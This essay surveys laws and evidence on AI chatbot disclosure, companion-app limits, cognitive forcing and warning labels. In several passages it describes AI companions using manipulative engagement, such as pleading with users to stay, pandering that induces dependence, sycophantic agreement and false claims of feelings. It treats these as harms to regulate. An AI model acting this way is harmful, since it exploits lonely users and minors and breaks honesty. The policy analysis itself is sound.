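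Other limits concern dependence. Washington's law requires operators to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" when they have reason to believe that a user is a minor. Wiley Connect's examples include praise that prolongs a conversation, simulated romantic relationships, and discouraging a user from leaving or seeking support elsewhere. Connecticut forbids companies to offer a chatbot that falls below industry standards for preventing such techniques, so the strength of its rule depends on how strict those standards are. Many companion laws also require measures against suicide and self-harm, which can protect users whether or not they overtrust the system.

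Consumer advocates in Europe want similar limits for children. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that companies should build child protection into the platform itself as well as its disclaimers, and calls for restrictions on emotionally manipulative interactions with minors.

### China's rules on human-like services

China has gone further than any of the US states described here. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover customer service, question answering, work assistants or educational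 tools unless these involve such interaction.

City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a law firm's full Japanese translation of the measures. Article 8 forbids pandering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships, and forbids psychologically manipulating them into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks, and bars it from prolonging the conversation to keep the user from leaving.

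The ban on pandering comes close to a legal rule against sycophancy, but it applies only where flattery leads to dependence and damages relationships. The measures do not cover an office assistant that praises a manager's bad plan.

Article 18 requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and to display a prominent reminder, such as a pop-up, when they find signs of excessive dependence. Providers must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents the two-hourly reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but City-Yuwa's translation contains no such condition. Reminders triggered by signs of dependence have a clear advantage over scheduled ones because they reach the people who need them without tiring everyone else. However,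 they reduce users' privacy, since the provider has to monitor intimate conversations to find those signs.

Minors get the strictest protection. Providers may not offer them virtual partners or virtual relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. Providers must assess the safety of a service before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones, and app stores must check that they have. Fines under the measures themselves are low, ranging from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious or uncorrected breaches and up to 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) where the breach has harmed someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would hurt a large company far more. Article 7 also commits the state to promoting AI literacy, so China is using both remedies.

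| Law | In force from | Notice at the start | Reminders | Limits on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Yes, unless AI use is obvious | Likely to be necessary for companions and other riskier uses | None in this article |
| Maine | September 2025 | Where the chatbot may mislead a reasonable consumer | None | None |
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Yes, for companions | Every three hours | None on human-like cues |
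| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Where the chatbot may mislead; always for known minors | Every three hours for known minors | No sexually explicit material for known minors |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | 1 July 2026 | None | None | No claim to be a mental health professional |
| China's Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | Yes | Every two hours, and on signs of dependence | No pandering that induces dependence; no virtual partners for minors |
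| Connecticut SB 5 | 1 October 2026 | Yes, for companions | Every three hours; hourly for minors | Must meet industry standards against manipulative techniques |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Yes, for companions | Every three hours; hourly for minors | No manipulative techniques with minors |

Oregon's companion law takes effect on the same day as Washington's, and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists laws in Idaho and Nebraska that take effect on 1 July 2027.

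### Human-like cues that a rule could name

Few of these laws forbid a particular cue. California's definition of a companion chatbot mentions "anthropomorphic features" without listing them. New York's more specific definition covers systems that remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. However, New York uses these features only to decide which products need the notice, and an operator who gives the notice may keep all of them.

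A regulator who wanted to restrict the cues themselves would need a fuller list. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023), in *Mirages*, a review of why people see dialogue systems as human, sort the linguistic cues into four groups:

- Voice includes pitch, accent and hesitations such as "um".
- Content includes claims to think or feel, expressions of empathy, accounts of human activities, and the pronoun "I".
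- Register and style include small talk, expressions of confidence or doubt, and a consistent persona.
- Roles include the obliging servant and the expert without qualifications.

Some of these cues would be much easier to regulate than others. An AI system's claim that "I had dinner with my sister" is false whatever one thinks about machine minds, and an inspector can find it in a transcript. "I missed you" is almost as easy to find. Warmth would be harder to regulate because it is a matter of degree, and nobody has agreed on a threshold. Other cues are useful. A maths tutor is better if it remembers which problems a pupil got wrong, but memory is also one of the features New York uses to define an AI companion.

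Appearance and product design add cues that a list of linguistic features leaves out. The European Commission says that a human profile picture, a natural-sounding voice and advanced personalisation may affect how obvious it is that a system is AI. In principle, this gives providers an incentive to make their systems look and sound like machines, because they would then have a better claim to the obviousness exception. The incentive is small, since the exception is very narrow and a notice costs very little.

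Different cues also encourage different mistaken beliefs. A human photograph encourages people to think a person is typing, and claims of feeling encourage them to think the system cares. Both have attracted lawmakers' attention. Confident wording encourages people to overtrust the system's accuracy, but the laws described here barely address it, apart from the bans on false credentials. The mistaken belief that a system is impartial is even harder to address. Sycophantic replies often sound detached already, so a rule that removed warmth would leave their bias in place and might make them sound more neutral.

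### Developers' own rules

Some developers voluntarily restrict how their models present themselves. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training to shape their behavior. Under the constitution, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Businesses that build products on Claude may give it another name and personality, but they may not have it claim to be human to such a user. Because the rule covers only sincere questions, Claude can still play a person in a story at the user's request. The constitution also allows Claude to support a user who relies on it emotionally, while showing that it cares about the user having other sources of support.

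The rule about sincere questions closely matches the duty that the European Commission finds in Article 50(1), but it operates in the model itself. A small company that builds a helpdesk chatbot on such a model gets the behaviour without programming it. The Commission encourages developers to take measures at this level, partly because these measures make compliance easier for companies downstream.

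A developer's own rule gives the public limited protection. It binds one company, which can rewrite it, and training makes a behaviour likely but not certain. Like Utah's law, a rule that requires an honest answer to a direct question does little for people who never think to ask.

### Why the provider is well placed to act

The argument for putting the duty on providers starts with their control over how a system presents itself. A chatbot says "I missed you" because of choices made in training and design, which the provider can change. Users see only one version of the system and their own conversations, while the provider can give a warmer version to one group and a cooler version to another and compare what they do. The provider can also see how many people talk to the system for five hours a day, which no individual user could find out.

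The case for these duties is stronger when a system has many users. If a companion app has a million registered users, the point at which China requires a new safety assessment, an hour of teaching for each would take a million hours of their time, and some would forget the lesson by the following month. A small team can change the app's instructions once and reach everyone who opens it, including people who would never have signed up for a course.

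Many of them are private users, whom Article 4 does not cover. A design change requires no study or reading ability, and it works equally well outside a classroom and at any hour. It also keeps working when the user is upset and least likely to recall what she learned about sycophancy.

Competition gives supporters a reason to prefer law to voluntary restraint. Naveed and Fain found that users may trust a more accurate chatbot less. A provider that makes its product less flattering may therefore lose customers to a rival that does not, even if its users would be better off. A rule that binds every provider removes much of that disadvantage. This seems to me the best argument for legislation, because it explains why one company's good intentions may not be enough.

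Supporters can also defend disclosure without claiming that it changes behaviour. People have an interest in not being deceived about whether they are confiding in a person, and a company wrongs them by letting them believe they are, even if knowing the truth would not have changed what they did. The European Commission likewise refers to personal autonomy and human dignity. If this argument succeeds, it justifies the notice as a matter of honesty but gives no reason to expect less overtrust in the system's accuracy.

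The argument from control supports limits on conduct much better than it supports disclosure duties. The provider does the work of complying with a limit on conduct, but a notice leaves the checking to the user.

It is also not always clear who controls the cues. One company may train the model and another write the persona, and on platforms such as Character.AI users design characters themselves. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies an existing system and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of the new one, so the duty falls on a business that can change the cues. The duty still does not reach open models that people run privately.

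A uniform rule also has a drawback. The provider knows how its product behaves but much less about the person using it. The same affectionate reply may mislead a lonely teenager and amuse a novelist testing dialogue. This is a reason to restrict false claims and manipulation, which few users would want to keep, before restricting warmth in general.

### When the user already knows

In *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, Frei and Sparzynski (2025) object to the design of Article 50(1). Someone who installs a companion app, chooses its name and adjusts its personality knows that it is software, so its artificial nature may count as obvious and the duty to disclose it may not apply. Yet these users are the most likely to become attached, so the law could require no disclosure where the emotional risk is greatest. Frei and Sparzynski see the same weakness in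 Maine's law, which applies only where a reasonable consumer might think the chatbot is human.

They made this argument ten months before the European Commission published its guidelines, which address much of it. The Commission says that providers cannot rely on the exception if a system is open to the general public, including people for whom its nature is less obvious, such as children or people with low AI literacy. Most companion apps would seem to fit that description. The Commission also lists AI companions among the cases where reminders are likely to be necessary. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU could interpret "obvious" more favorably to providers. A provider that verified its users' ages and admitted only adults would have a better argument than most for relying on the exception.

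Lawmakers can avoid the problem by leaving out the exception. New York's section on notices has none, so an operator must remind even a user who built her own companion. California's law makes no exception for known minors. Bores's argument supports this approach, since an interruption may have some value even to a person who already knows the information in it.

These replies do not answer Frei and Sparzynski's second objection, which is that people attribute feelings to systems they know to be machines, so restoring the notice only repeats a fact the user has already accepted. They would prefer notices that explain more, and point to a North Carolina bill that would require companions to disclose that they are statistical models and do not experience emotions such as love. They also warn that reminding users that a system is artificial can backfire, because some people, particularly the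 socially anxious, confide more in a machine. So they suggest further duties, including a duty of loyalty to users and limits on features that encourage dependence, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals, human-like voices and invented backstories. They add that the limits should still allow an experience that users find worthwhile.

Limits on conduct avoid the obviousness problem because they apply whether or not the user knows she is talking to AI. In the United States, however, limits aimed at dependence mostly protect minors. A 45-year-old woman in Washington may have talked to the same AI companion every night for a year. From January, the operator will have to tell her that it is not human, which she already knows. But the ban on manipulative engagement techniques will not cover her, so the companion will still be allowed to plead with her to stay when she tries to log off. In China,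 the same behaviour would be unlawful whatever her age.

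## The case that neither is enough

The woman in Washington would gain little from either remedy, because she already knows that her companion is software and a course would mostly repeat this. Critics of both remedies conclude that lawmakers should worry less about what users know and more about what companies build. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) makes this case for Data & Society, a research institute that has spent over a year studying how people use chatbots for emotional support. The users it studied generally understood what a chatbot is and found comfort in it anyway. Oduro therefore thinks notices are a poor way to prevent harm and asks US states for design limits, independent audits and penalties.

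### The argument against mandated disclosure

A broader version of this criticism predates today's chatbots. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) examined laws that require one party to give another a standard set of information before a decision. It found several hundred such statutes in three US states, on subjects from mortgages to dog breeding. After surveying research on whether these laws work, it concluded that mandated disclosure regularly fails and that the failure is inherent in the method.

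*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of the book that followed, distinguishes overload, which is too much information in one notice, from accumulation, which is too many notices. A US regulator once produced a mortgage form that did well in tests, but borrowers receive at least 50 forms when they buy a home. Each lawmaker considers only the problem at hand, so together they use up people's attention. A notice that a chatbot is AI is too short to cause overload, but it adds to accumulation, because someone who uses a bank's chatbot, a shop's helpdesk and a companion app in one day may see much the same sentence three times.

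The professors also argue that people don't want to make every decision by gathering and weighing information, which is one reason they leave so much of it unread. Even willing readers struggle to apply what they read. European guidelines on medicines define a "common" side effect as one that affects 1–10% of patients. On average, patients took the word to mean about 45%, and doctors about 25%. A notice that AI "can make mistakes" is even vaguer than the word "common".

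Companies can also obey a disclosure law without informing anyone. When US health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might affect treatment. Worse, Ben-Shahar and Schneider think disclosure drives out better regulation, because lawmakers can claim to have acted. New York's AI companion law fits that description fairly well, since it doesn't restrict human-like cues.

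The argument applies only partly to literacy mandates. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that information can help people, but they object to the standard notice. A course can explain, answer questions and be tailored to the learner's job. But courses accumulate, as notices do. A new course on AI has to compete for employees' attention with those on data protection, fire safety and fraudulent emails.

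### Replies in defence of disclosure

In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb (2015) accepts much of this criticism for notices meant to support careful deliberation. Simple or vivid notices may instead work by making one consideration prominent at the moment of choice. Bubb cites a study in which posting calorie counts at Starbucks cut average calories per purchase by 6%, although customers' knowledge of the counts did not measurably improve.

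But such a notice pushes everyone in the same direction. Bubb calculates from survey data that 41.5% of smokers underestimated their risk of dying from smoking. A frightening picture that raised everyone's estimate would correct those smokers' estimates but move the other 58.5% further from the truth. An alarming notice on a chatbot would likewise reduce the trust of people who already trust it too little. Bubb concludes that regulators should test each disclosure instead of presuming that disclosure works or fails.

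Eric Orts, another law professor, points out in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that a notice can also change what companies do. Fuel economy figures and energy labels may push manufacturers to improve their products, and financial reporting probably reduces fraud. Both can happen even if few customers study the figures. But this only works when the disclosed fact differs between products. Every chatbot is AI, so disclosing that gives no provider a reason to improve. Publishing a chatbot's error rate, or how often it sides with users who are wrong, might give its provider a reason. I find this the most promising defence of disclosure, but it supports a different disclosure from the one in Article 50(1).

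Showing notices only when a user is at risk would reduce the number they see, making each one easier to notice. Oduro doubts that notices of AI status do much, but wants emotionally heavy exchanges to include disclosures of the system's limits and the signs of dependence. However, Oduro also asks for frequent reminders, which would increase the number of notices.

### The safety engineer's order

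Safety engineers rank protective measures by how little they depend on the person at risk. For a machine that cuts sheet metal, the best measure is to redesign the process so that nobody's hand goes near the blade. If that is impossible, engineers fit a guard that stops the blade when opened. They use signs and training for whatever risk is left. These rank last because, unlike a guard, they depend on workers being alert, remembering the training, and noticing, understanding and obeying the signs. The same ranking might apply to AI.

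| Measure | Cutting machine | Chatbot that gives wrong answers | Companion that seems to care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Keep hands away from the blade by design | Train the model to make fewer errors | Stop it claiming to miss the user |
| Guard against it | Stop the blade when the cover opens | Make users answer before they see its advice | Pause the conversation after long use |
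| Warn or train | Safety sign or course | "AI can make mistakes", or a literacy course | "This is not a human", or a literacy course |

A literacy mandate belongs in the bottom row, but a self-presentation duty can belong in any row, depending on what it requires of the provider. Nevada's ban on programming a chatbot to imply that it can provide mental health care counts as a design change because it removes a misleading claim. Article 50(1) adds a warning. A reminder that the user can dismiss at once is also a warning, but one that stops the conversation for ten minutes is a guard, even if the words are the same.

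A design change removes only the hazard it addresses. A chatbot that never claims to have feelings can still invent a court case.

Oduro mostly proposes design changes and safeguards. Chatbots would be banned from simulating human presence or encouraging users to isolate themselves, and would have to reduce the intensity of a conversation after a time. Oduro would also have companies treat sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions as safety failures. These limits would protect adults as well as children, so the Washington companion could no longer plead with its user to stay.

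The order is hard to apply to AI because the fluent, wide-ranging answers that mislead people are also what they came for, whereas the blade can be kept away from the hand. No one can remove every error, and users may check less as errors become rarer. Even so, reducing errors can help more than making users more vigilant. The user in the first section's example accepted 16 of 20 wrong answers. If a better model gave only five wrong answers in 100 and she accepted all five, her rate of over-reliance would rise from 80% to 100%, but she would accept over two-thirds fewer errors. She would be worse off only if the remaining errors did much more damage.

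### When a warning does not excuse the design

Product liability law, which decides when makers and sellers must pay for injuries caused by defective products, contains a similar preference. American courts often consult the Restatements of Torts, which summarize the law on civil wrongs. According to FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability*, an earlier Restatement protected manufacturers who gave adequate warnings, while the newer one makes a warning just one factor for courts to consider.

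FindLaw describes a man who fitted a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim despite having seen a prominent warning that pictured a tyre exploding. The tyre he fitted exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that the manufacturer should have used a safer design that its competitors already used, and the Texas Supreme Court did not accept the warning as a complete defence. In *Hansen v. Sunnyside Products* (1997), which the legal research company Alexi quotes, a California appeal court had likewise held that an adequate warning defeats a claim of failure to warn but is only "one factor to be weighed in the balance" in a claim of defective design.

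The law-journal article *Restatement Third, Torts* explains that in most design cases, the newer Restatement requires the injured person to prove both that the product was dangerous and that a safer, reasonable alternative was available at the time of sale.

That proof may be easier to find for a chatbot than for a tyre, because a provider can run several versions of one model. Naveed and Fain made a chatbot more accurate when challenged by changing its instructions. A user harmed after a chatbot gave in to her mistaken view could point to such a version as the safer design. The provider might reply that users trusted that version less, so it was a worse product. The user would also have to persuade the court that a chatbot counts as a product, and that she would have acted differently if it had disagreed with her.

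Liability spares lawmakers from having to list every harmful cue in advance. A provider that expects to pay for foreseeable injuries has a reason to look for them in its own data. But much of the harm from overtrust is too small or too hard to prove for a lawsuit. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that most missing disclosures don't injure anyone enough to provoke litigation, and the same is true of a wasted afternoon or a needless quarrel. Fear of lawsuits could also lead providers to refuse medical or legal questions that their models usually answer correctly. Oduro's audits, incident reports to state attorneys general and complaint procedures with human review are partly a way to catch problems that would never reach a court.

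### Friction before accepting an answer

The remaining alternative leaves the model as it is and changes how people receive its advice. Cognitive forcing does this by interrupting a quick, intuitive decision so that the person has to think. It came to AI from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical research in which such measures improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did. This suggests that help at the moment of decision works better than an earlier lesson, which is awkward for literacy mandates.

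Their own experiment predates ChatGPT. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made others click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer.

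When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, participants followed it 64% of the time without forcing and 48% with it. With forcing, the share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People with no AI got 49% right on the same questions, so forcing removed only part of the harm from the AI's wrong advice. On the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

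Forcing did not improve results across all the questions either. Participants identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, falling from about 72% to 67% by a rough calculation from the averages. This looks more like general caution towards the AI than a better ability to tell when it is wrong.

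Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. A provider that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably drop the forcing designs. Their benefit for the full decision was clear only among people who enjoy demanding mental work, although people who enjoy it less also became better at spotting the right ingredient.

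Tests with language models have been less encouraging. In the experiment with law-school questions, Bo and colleagues gave one group GPT-4o's reasoning without its final answer, so they had to work out what it recommended. This group followed wrong advice 37% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw the ordinary advice. They also followed right advice less often, 58% of the time compared with 66%, though that difference could have been due to chance. In the experiment with jars, where participants had to do a calculation to get the answer, both falls were large and statistically significant. Right advice influenced people's estimates 67% of the time instead of 91%, and wrong advice 57% instead of 85%.

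Everyone in that experiment answered alone first, which is itself a kind of forcing, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helps. But answering first was not enough, since people who then saw ordinary advice still accepted more than half of the wrong answers on the logic questions.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested friction on longer work. They asked 214 people to review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final judgement, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, and some had to do both. A control group only clicked to proceed.

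The abstract reports that the question about assumptions was the most effective at reducing over-reliance. But the only significant difference in over-reliance was between the group asked about assumptions and the group asked about a failed step. Neither differed significantly from the control group. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the control group. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that either question is better than none. Participants considered the question about a failed step more helpful, although the group that answered it had the highest rate of over-reliance.

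Results elsewhere are mixed too. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of defences against manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The *AI Watchdog* literature review found no test of forcing against manipulation in long conversations, where users of companion chatbots would need it. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), Welzel and Vincent built an interface that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestions. It seemed to make users more aware of what they were reusing, but only four people tried it.

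The amount of friction also matters. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work in which users skimmed when there was too little friction and were burdened for no benefit when there was too much. Friction can also lose its effect with repetition, as notices do. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians and a proposal to use friction selectively.

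Making people pause is of limited use if checking is still hard. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers, while explanations made them rely on the model more. A link to the exact passage that supports an answer may therefore help more than a 30-second delay.

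It makes more sense to require such measures where a mistake would be serious and checking is quick than for every recipe or holiday plan, which would be absurd. Employers can adopt them without waiting for a law. A law firm, for example, could refuse to file any brief until someone had found every cited case in a legal database. That rule would have caught the six invented cases, whatever the lawyers believed about the chatbot.

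## What warning labels have changed in other fields

A warning works only if its reader responds to it, unlike a law firm's rule that someone must look up every cited case. Governments have put warnings on cigarettes, alcohol and food for decades, and software companies and social media platforms have added their own, so there is plenty of evidence on how people respond. Labels often raise awareness, but they change behaviour less often and usually only slightly. Some food labels have also led manufacturers to change their recipes, which can help customers who never read the label.

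### Cigarettes

More than 120 countries require pictures of the harms of smoking on cigarette packs. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) tested whether pictures do more than words in a randomised trial of 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina. The smokers brought in their cigarettes every week for four weeks, and staff stuck labels on the packs. Half got a text warning on the side of the pack, as US law already required, and the other half got a picture and text covering the top half of the front and back.

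During the trial, 40% of smokers given picture warnings tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of those given text warnings. By the end, 5.7% had gone a week without smoking, compared with 3.8%. The difference is 19 more people in every thousand, a small effect per smoker that adds up to a large one across a country. However, the smokers reported their own behaviour, and the four-week trial was too short to show how many went back to smoking.

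Picture warnings on cigarette packs made smokers more afraid and led them to think and talk more about quitting, without changing how likely they thought they were to come to harm. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior because they are upsetting* attributes the effect to how upsetting the pictures are, and adds that they are memorable. Most of these smokers presumably already knew that smoking was dangerous, so the pictures seem to have reminded them of the danger rather than taught them about it.

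Graphic warnings may have less effect on smokers who aren't ready to quit. In *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) recruited 357 such daily smokers in San Diego. For three months, the smokers bought cigarettes in ordinary US packs, blank packs, or packs with graphic Australian warnings, such as a picture of a gangrenous foot. Thoughts of quitting rose by up to 0.60 points on a four-point scale among smokers with the graphic packs, compared with 0.34 among those with ordinary packs. But all three groups were smoking about two fewer cigarettes a day by the end, and saliva tests for traces of nicotine also showed no difference between them. Only 16 people had stopped for 30 days, so the trial was far too small to detect a difference in quitting like the one Brewer and colleagues found.

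*Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many studies, found clearer support for pictures. Pictorial warnings did better than text on 20 of 25 outcomes, including intentions to quit, but the paper called for more research on their effects on smoking itself. Studies of whole populations conflict. Strong and colleagues cite one that linked graphic warnings to less smoking in Canada and another, covering 60 countries, that found no such link.

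### Alcohol

Whitehorse, the capital of Yukon in northern Canada, was a good place for a field test of alcohol labels because a single government-run store sells nearly all the alcohol that people take home. From November 2017, staff stuck about 300,000 bright yellow and red labels on 98% of the containers sold. One said that alcohol can cause cancer, including breast and colon cancer; another gave low-risk drinking guidelines; and a third gave the number of standard drinks in the container. Only about a quarter of the people surveyed had known of the link with cancer, according to *Improving Knowledge that Alcohol Can Cause Cancer is Associated with Consumer Support*.

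*The Effects of Alcohol Warning Labels on Population Alcohol Consumption* (Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues, 2020) compared sales in Whitehorse with earlier sales there and with sales in neighbouring areas that kept their old labels. Alcohol sales per person fell by 6.3% while the new labels were in use. Sales of the few products without labels rose by 6.9%, perhaps because some customers were avoiding the warnings. That rise was only about 0.06 drinks per person a month, while sales of labelled products fell by 2.9 drinks, so switching explains very little of the fall.

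It is harder to know whether the labels caused that fall. The cancer warning went on containers for only a month. The programme stopped after complaints from the alcohol industry, then resumed with only the other two labels, which gave drinking guidelines and drink counts. Sales were down 2.3% in the opening weeks, 4.2% in the next three months, when staff added no new labels, and 11.4% once those two labels were on the containers. After the experiment ended and the old pregnancy warning returned, sales were down 11.9%.

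Zhao and colleagues suggest that the messages had a cumulative effect, reinforced by heavy media coverage of the dispute. That is possible, but the biggest fall came after the labels had gone, which fits this explanation poorly. Because only one town got the labels, something else that happened there could have caused the fall. A government also could not count on a similar dispute to publicise every new label.

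In a randomised trial with real purchases, health warnings made no detectable difference to the amount of alcohol people chose or bought, with or without pictures. Clarke, Ferrar and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of health warning labels and calorie labels on selection and purchasing*, asked 651 people in England and Wales who regularly bought beer or wine online to choose drinks in a simulated supermarket. Participants knew they would then have to buy the drinks from a real supermarket with their own money. The group that chose the most alcohol on average had seen both picture warnings and calorie counts. The researchers had used warnings that did well in earlier online studies, where the purchases were imaginary.

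*The effect of alcohol health warning labels on knowledge* (2024) found that the labels increased knowledge that alcohol causes cancer, with similar results across several European countries. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* (2025), a review of reviews, describes earlier work that linked mandatory warnings to intentions but not to drinking, although it rates some of that work at high risk of bias. *Impacts of alcohol health warning labels in a real-world setting* (Kokole, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for a randomised trial among supermarket customers in Barcelona, which may provide better evidence.

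### Food

The measured effect of calorie counts on menus can depend on where researchers test them. *A Meta-Analysis to Determine the Impact of Restaurant Menu Labeling on Calories* found that the counts reduced the calories US adults ordered or ate by 115 in laboratories, but made no significant difference in places where people normally eat out. Bubb cites a 6% fall in calories at Starbucks, which suggests that the effect is not always zero. Still, *The impact of the English calorie labelling policy on the energy content* reports that randomised trials in British workplace canteens have found little or no effect.

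Labels on the front of packaged food look more promising. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity* (2025) relies on a meta-analysis that found traffic-light labels, which mark each nutrient red, amber or green, cut the energy content of purchases by 6.5%, while labels warning of high levels of a nutrient cut it by 12.9%. To predict the effect on obesity in England, the modellers assumed that shoppers would keep responding the same way every year, because they had no evidence on whether the effect fades.

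### False news

Fact-checkers' warnings on social media have some of the clearest effects of any label. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, who judged true and false news posts with either no labels or warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%.

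Researchers had worried that the labels might backfire. In the United States, conservatives are more likely than others to see and share misinformation and less likely to trust fact-checkers, according to MIT Sloan's account of the work. But even among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the labels reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. Participants were judging posts for an experiment, which may have made them more attentive than when scrolling on a phone.

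Fact-check labels have an advantage over the others in this section because platforms put them only on false posts, so readers can benefit without becoming more suspicious of all news. This works only because a fact-checker has already done the checking. A platform that labelled every post "some news is false" wouldn't need fact-checkers, but it would lose most of the benefit.

### Why people stop noticing

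The best evidence on habituation comes from computer security, because computers show people the same warnings over and over. In the first experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), 15 people viewed security warnings mixed with pictures of ordinary software for half an hour a day over five days, while a scanner recorded their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes. Each time a warning reappeared, activity in brain areas that process images fell and the eyes settled on fewer points. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline over the week.

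Some of the warnings changed their appearance between showings, such as by turning red, gaining a symbol, wobbling or growing. People still got used to these, but more slowly. *From Warning to Wallpaper* found much the same with 25 people in a scanner and 80 others who used their own computers while the researchers tracked their cursor movements.

To measure behaviour as well as brain activity, Vance and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Each weekday, the students had to install and rank three phone apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a message listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers told students never to install an app that could do any of four things, such as delete their photos or charge purchases to their credit card, and tested them to make sure they knew the list. They also warned that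 students who reviewed too many such apps might lose course credit.

At the start, students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% among those who saw a message with a fixed design and 76% among those who saw a design that kept changing.

The students still knew what to avoid and cared about it, but many had stopped reading. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the four forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, and about harmless ones at 2. The picture warnings had the reverse effect, changing what smokers did without changing how risky they thought smoking was. The students' results also suggest that a literacy course or a notice can teach people about a danger without protecting them from it.

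About two-thirds of the messages in the experiment listed nothing dangerous, which probably taught students that they could safely click through. This problem is worse for AI notices, which are the same whether the answer is right or wrong. The app messages listed different permissions each time, so a student who read one could find out whether to worry.

The students saw about 71 messages each over the three weeks. A New Yorker who opens a companion app once a day would see that many notices in ten weeks. She may get used to them more slowly than the students did, since a day's rest restores some attention. A provider could also vary the design, a practical way to meet the European Commission's request to avoid "banner blindness". But a redesigned notice would only draw her attention to something she has already been told, that her companion is software.

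Repetition can also weaken a later, more important message. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then saw it with new contents. Only 14% immediately recognised the change. If a provider uses the same banner for a daily reminder and an urgent warning about medical advice, many users may miss the warning.

### Wording, timing and an easy way out

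Some warnings fail the first time people see them, before habituation can set in, partly because of the information on the label. *The effects of policy actions to improve population dietary patterns* describes a meta-analysis in which calorie counts alone reduced the calories people chose by 31, a difference that could have been due to chance. When menus also helped people interpret the number, such as by putting it in context, the reduction was 67 calories and statistically significant. A diner who reads "850 calories" has to know whether that is a lot, and a chatbot user who reads that her adviser is an AI has even less to help her work out what follows from that.

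The timing and placement of a warning also matter. A smoker sees the pack just before lighting a cigarette, and a reader sees the fact-checker's label along with the post. People seldom look for a warning that is somewhere else. In a World Health Organization study reported in BeverageDaily's *Alcohol labels should contain cancer risk warnings, says WHO* (2025), only 0.26% of shoppers scanned QR codes for health information. Few users would probably follow a chatbot's link to a page about its limitations, either. However, good placement is not enough, since Clarke and colleagues put well-tested warnings right beside the drinks and still found no effect.

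Labels changed behaviour most when the change was easy to make. To follow a fact-checker's warning, a reader only has to leave the post unshared. The students in the app experiment could choose another of the ten apps on offer that day. Smokers have to fight an addiction, and the pictures led an extra 2% to stop for a week. Ease is a plausible reason for the difference, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

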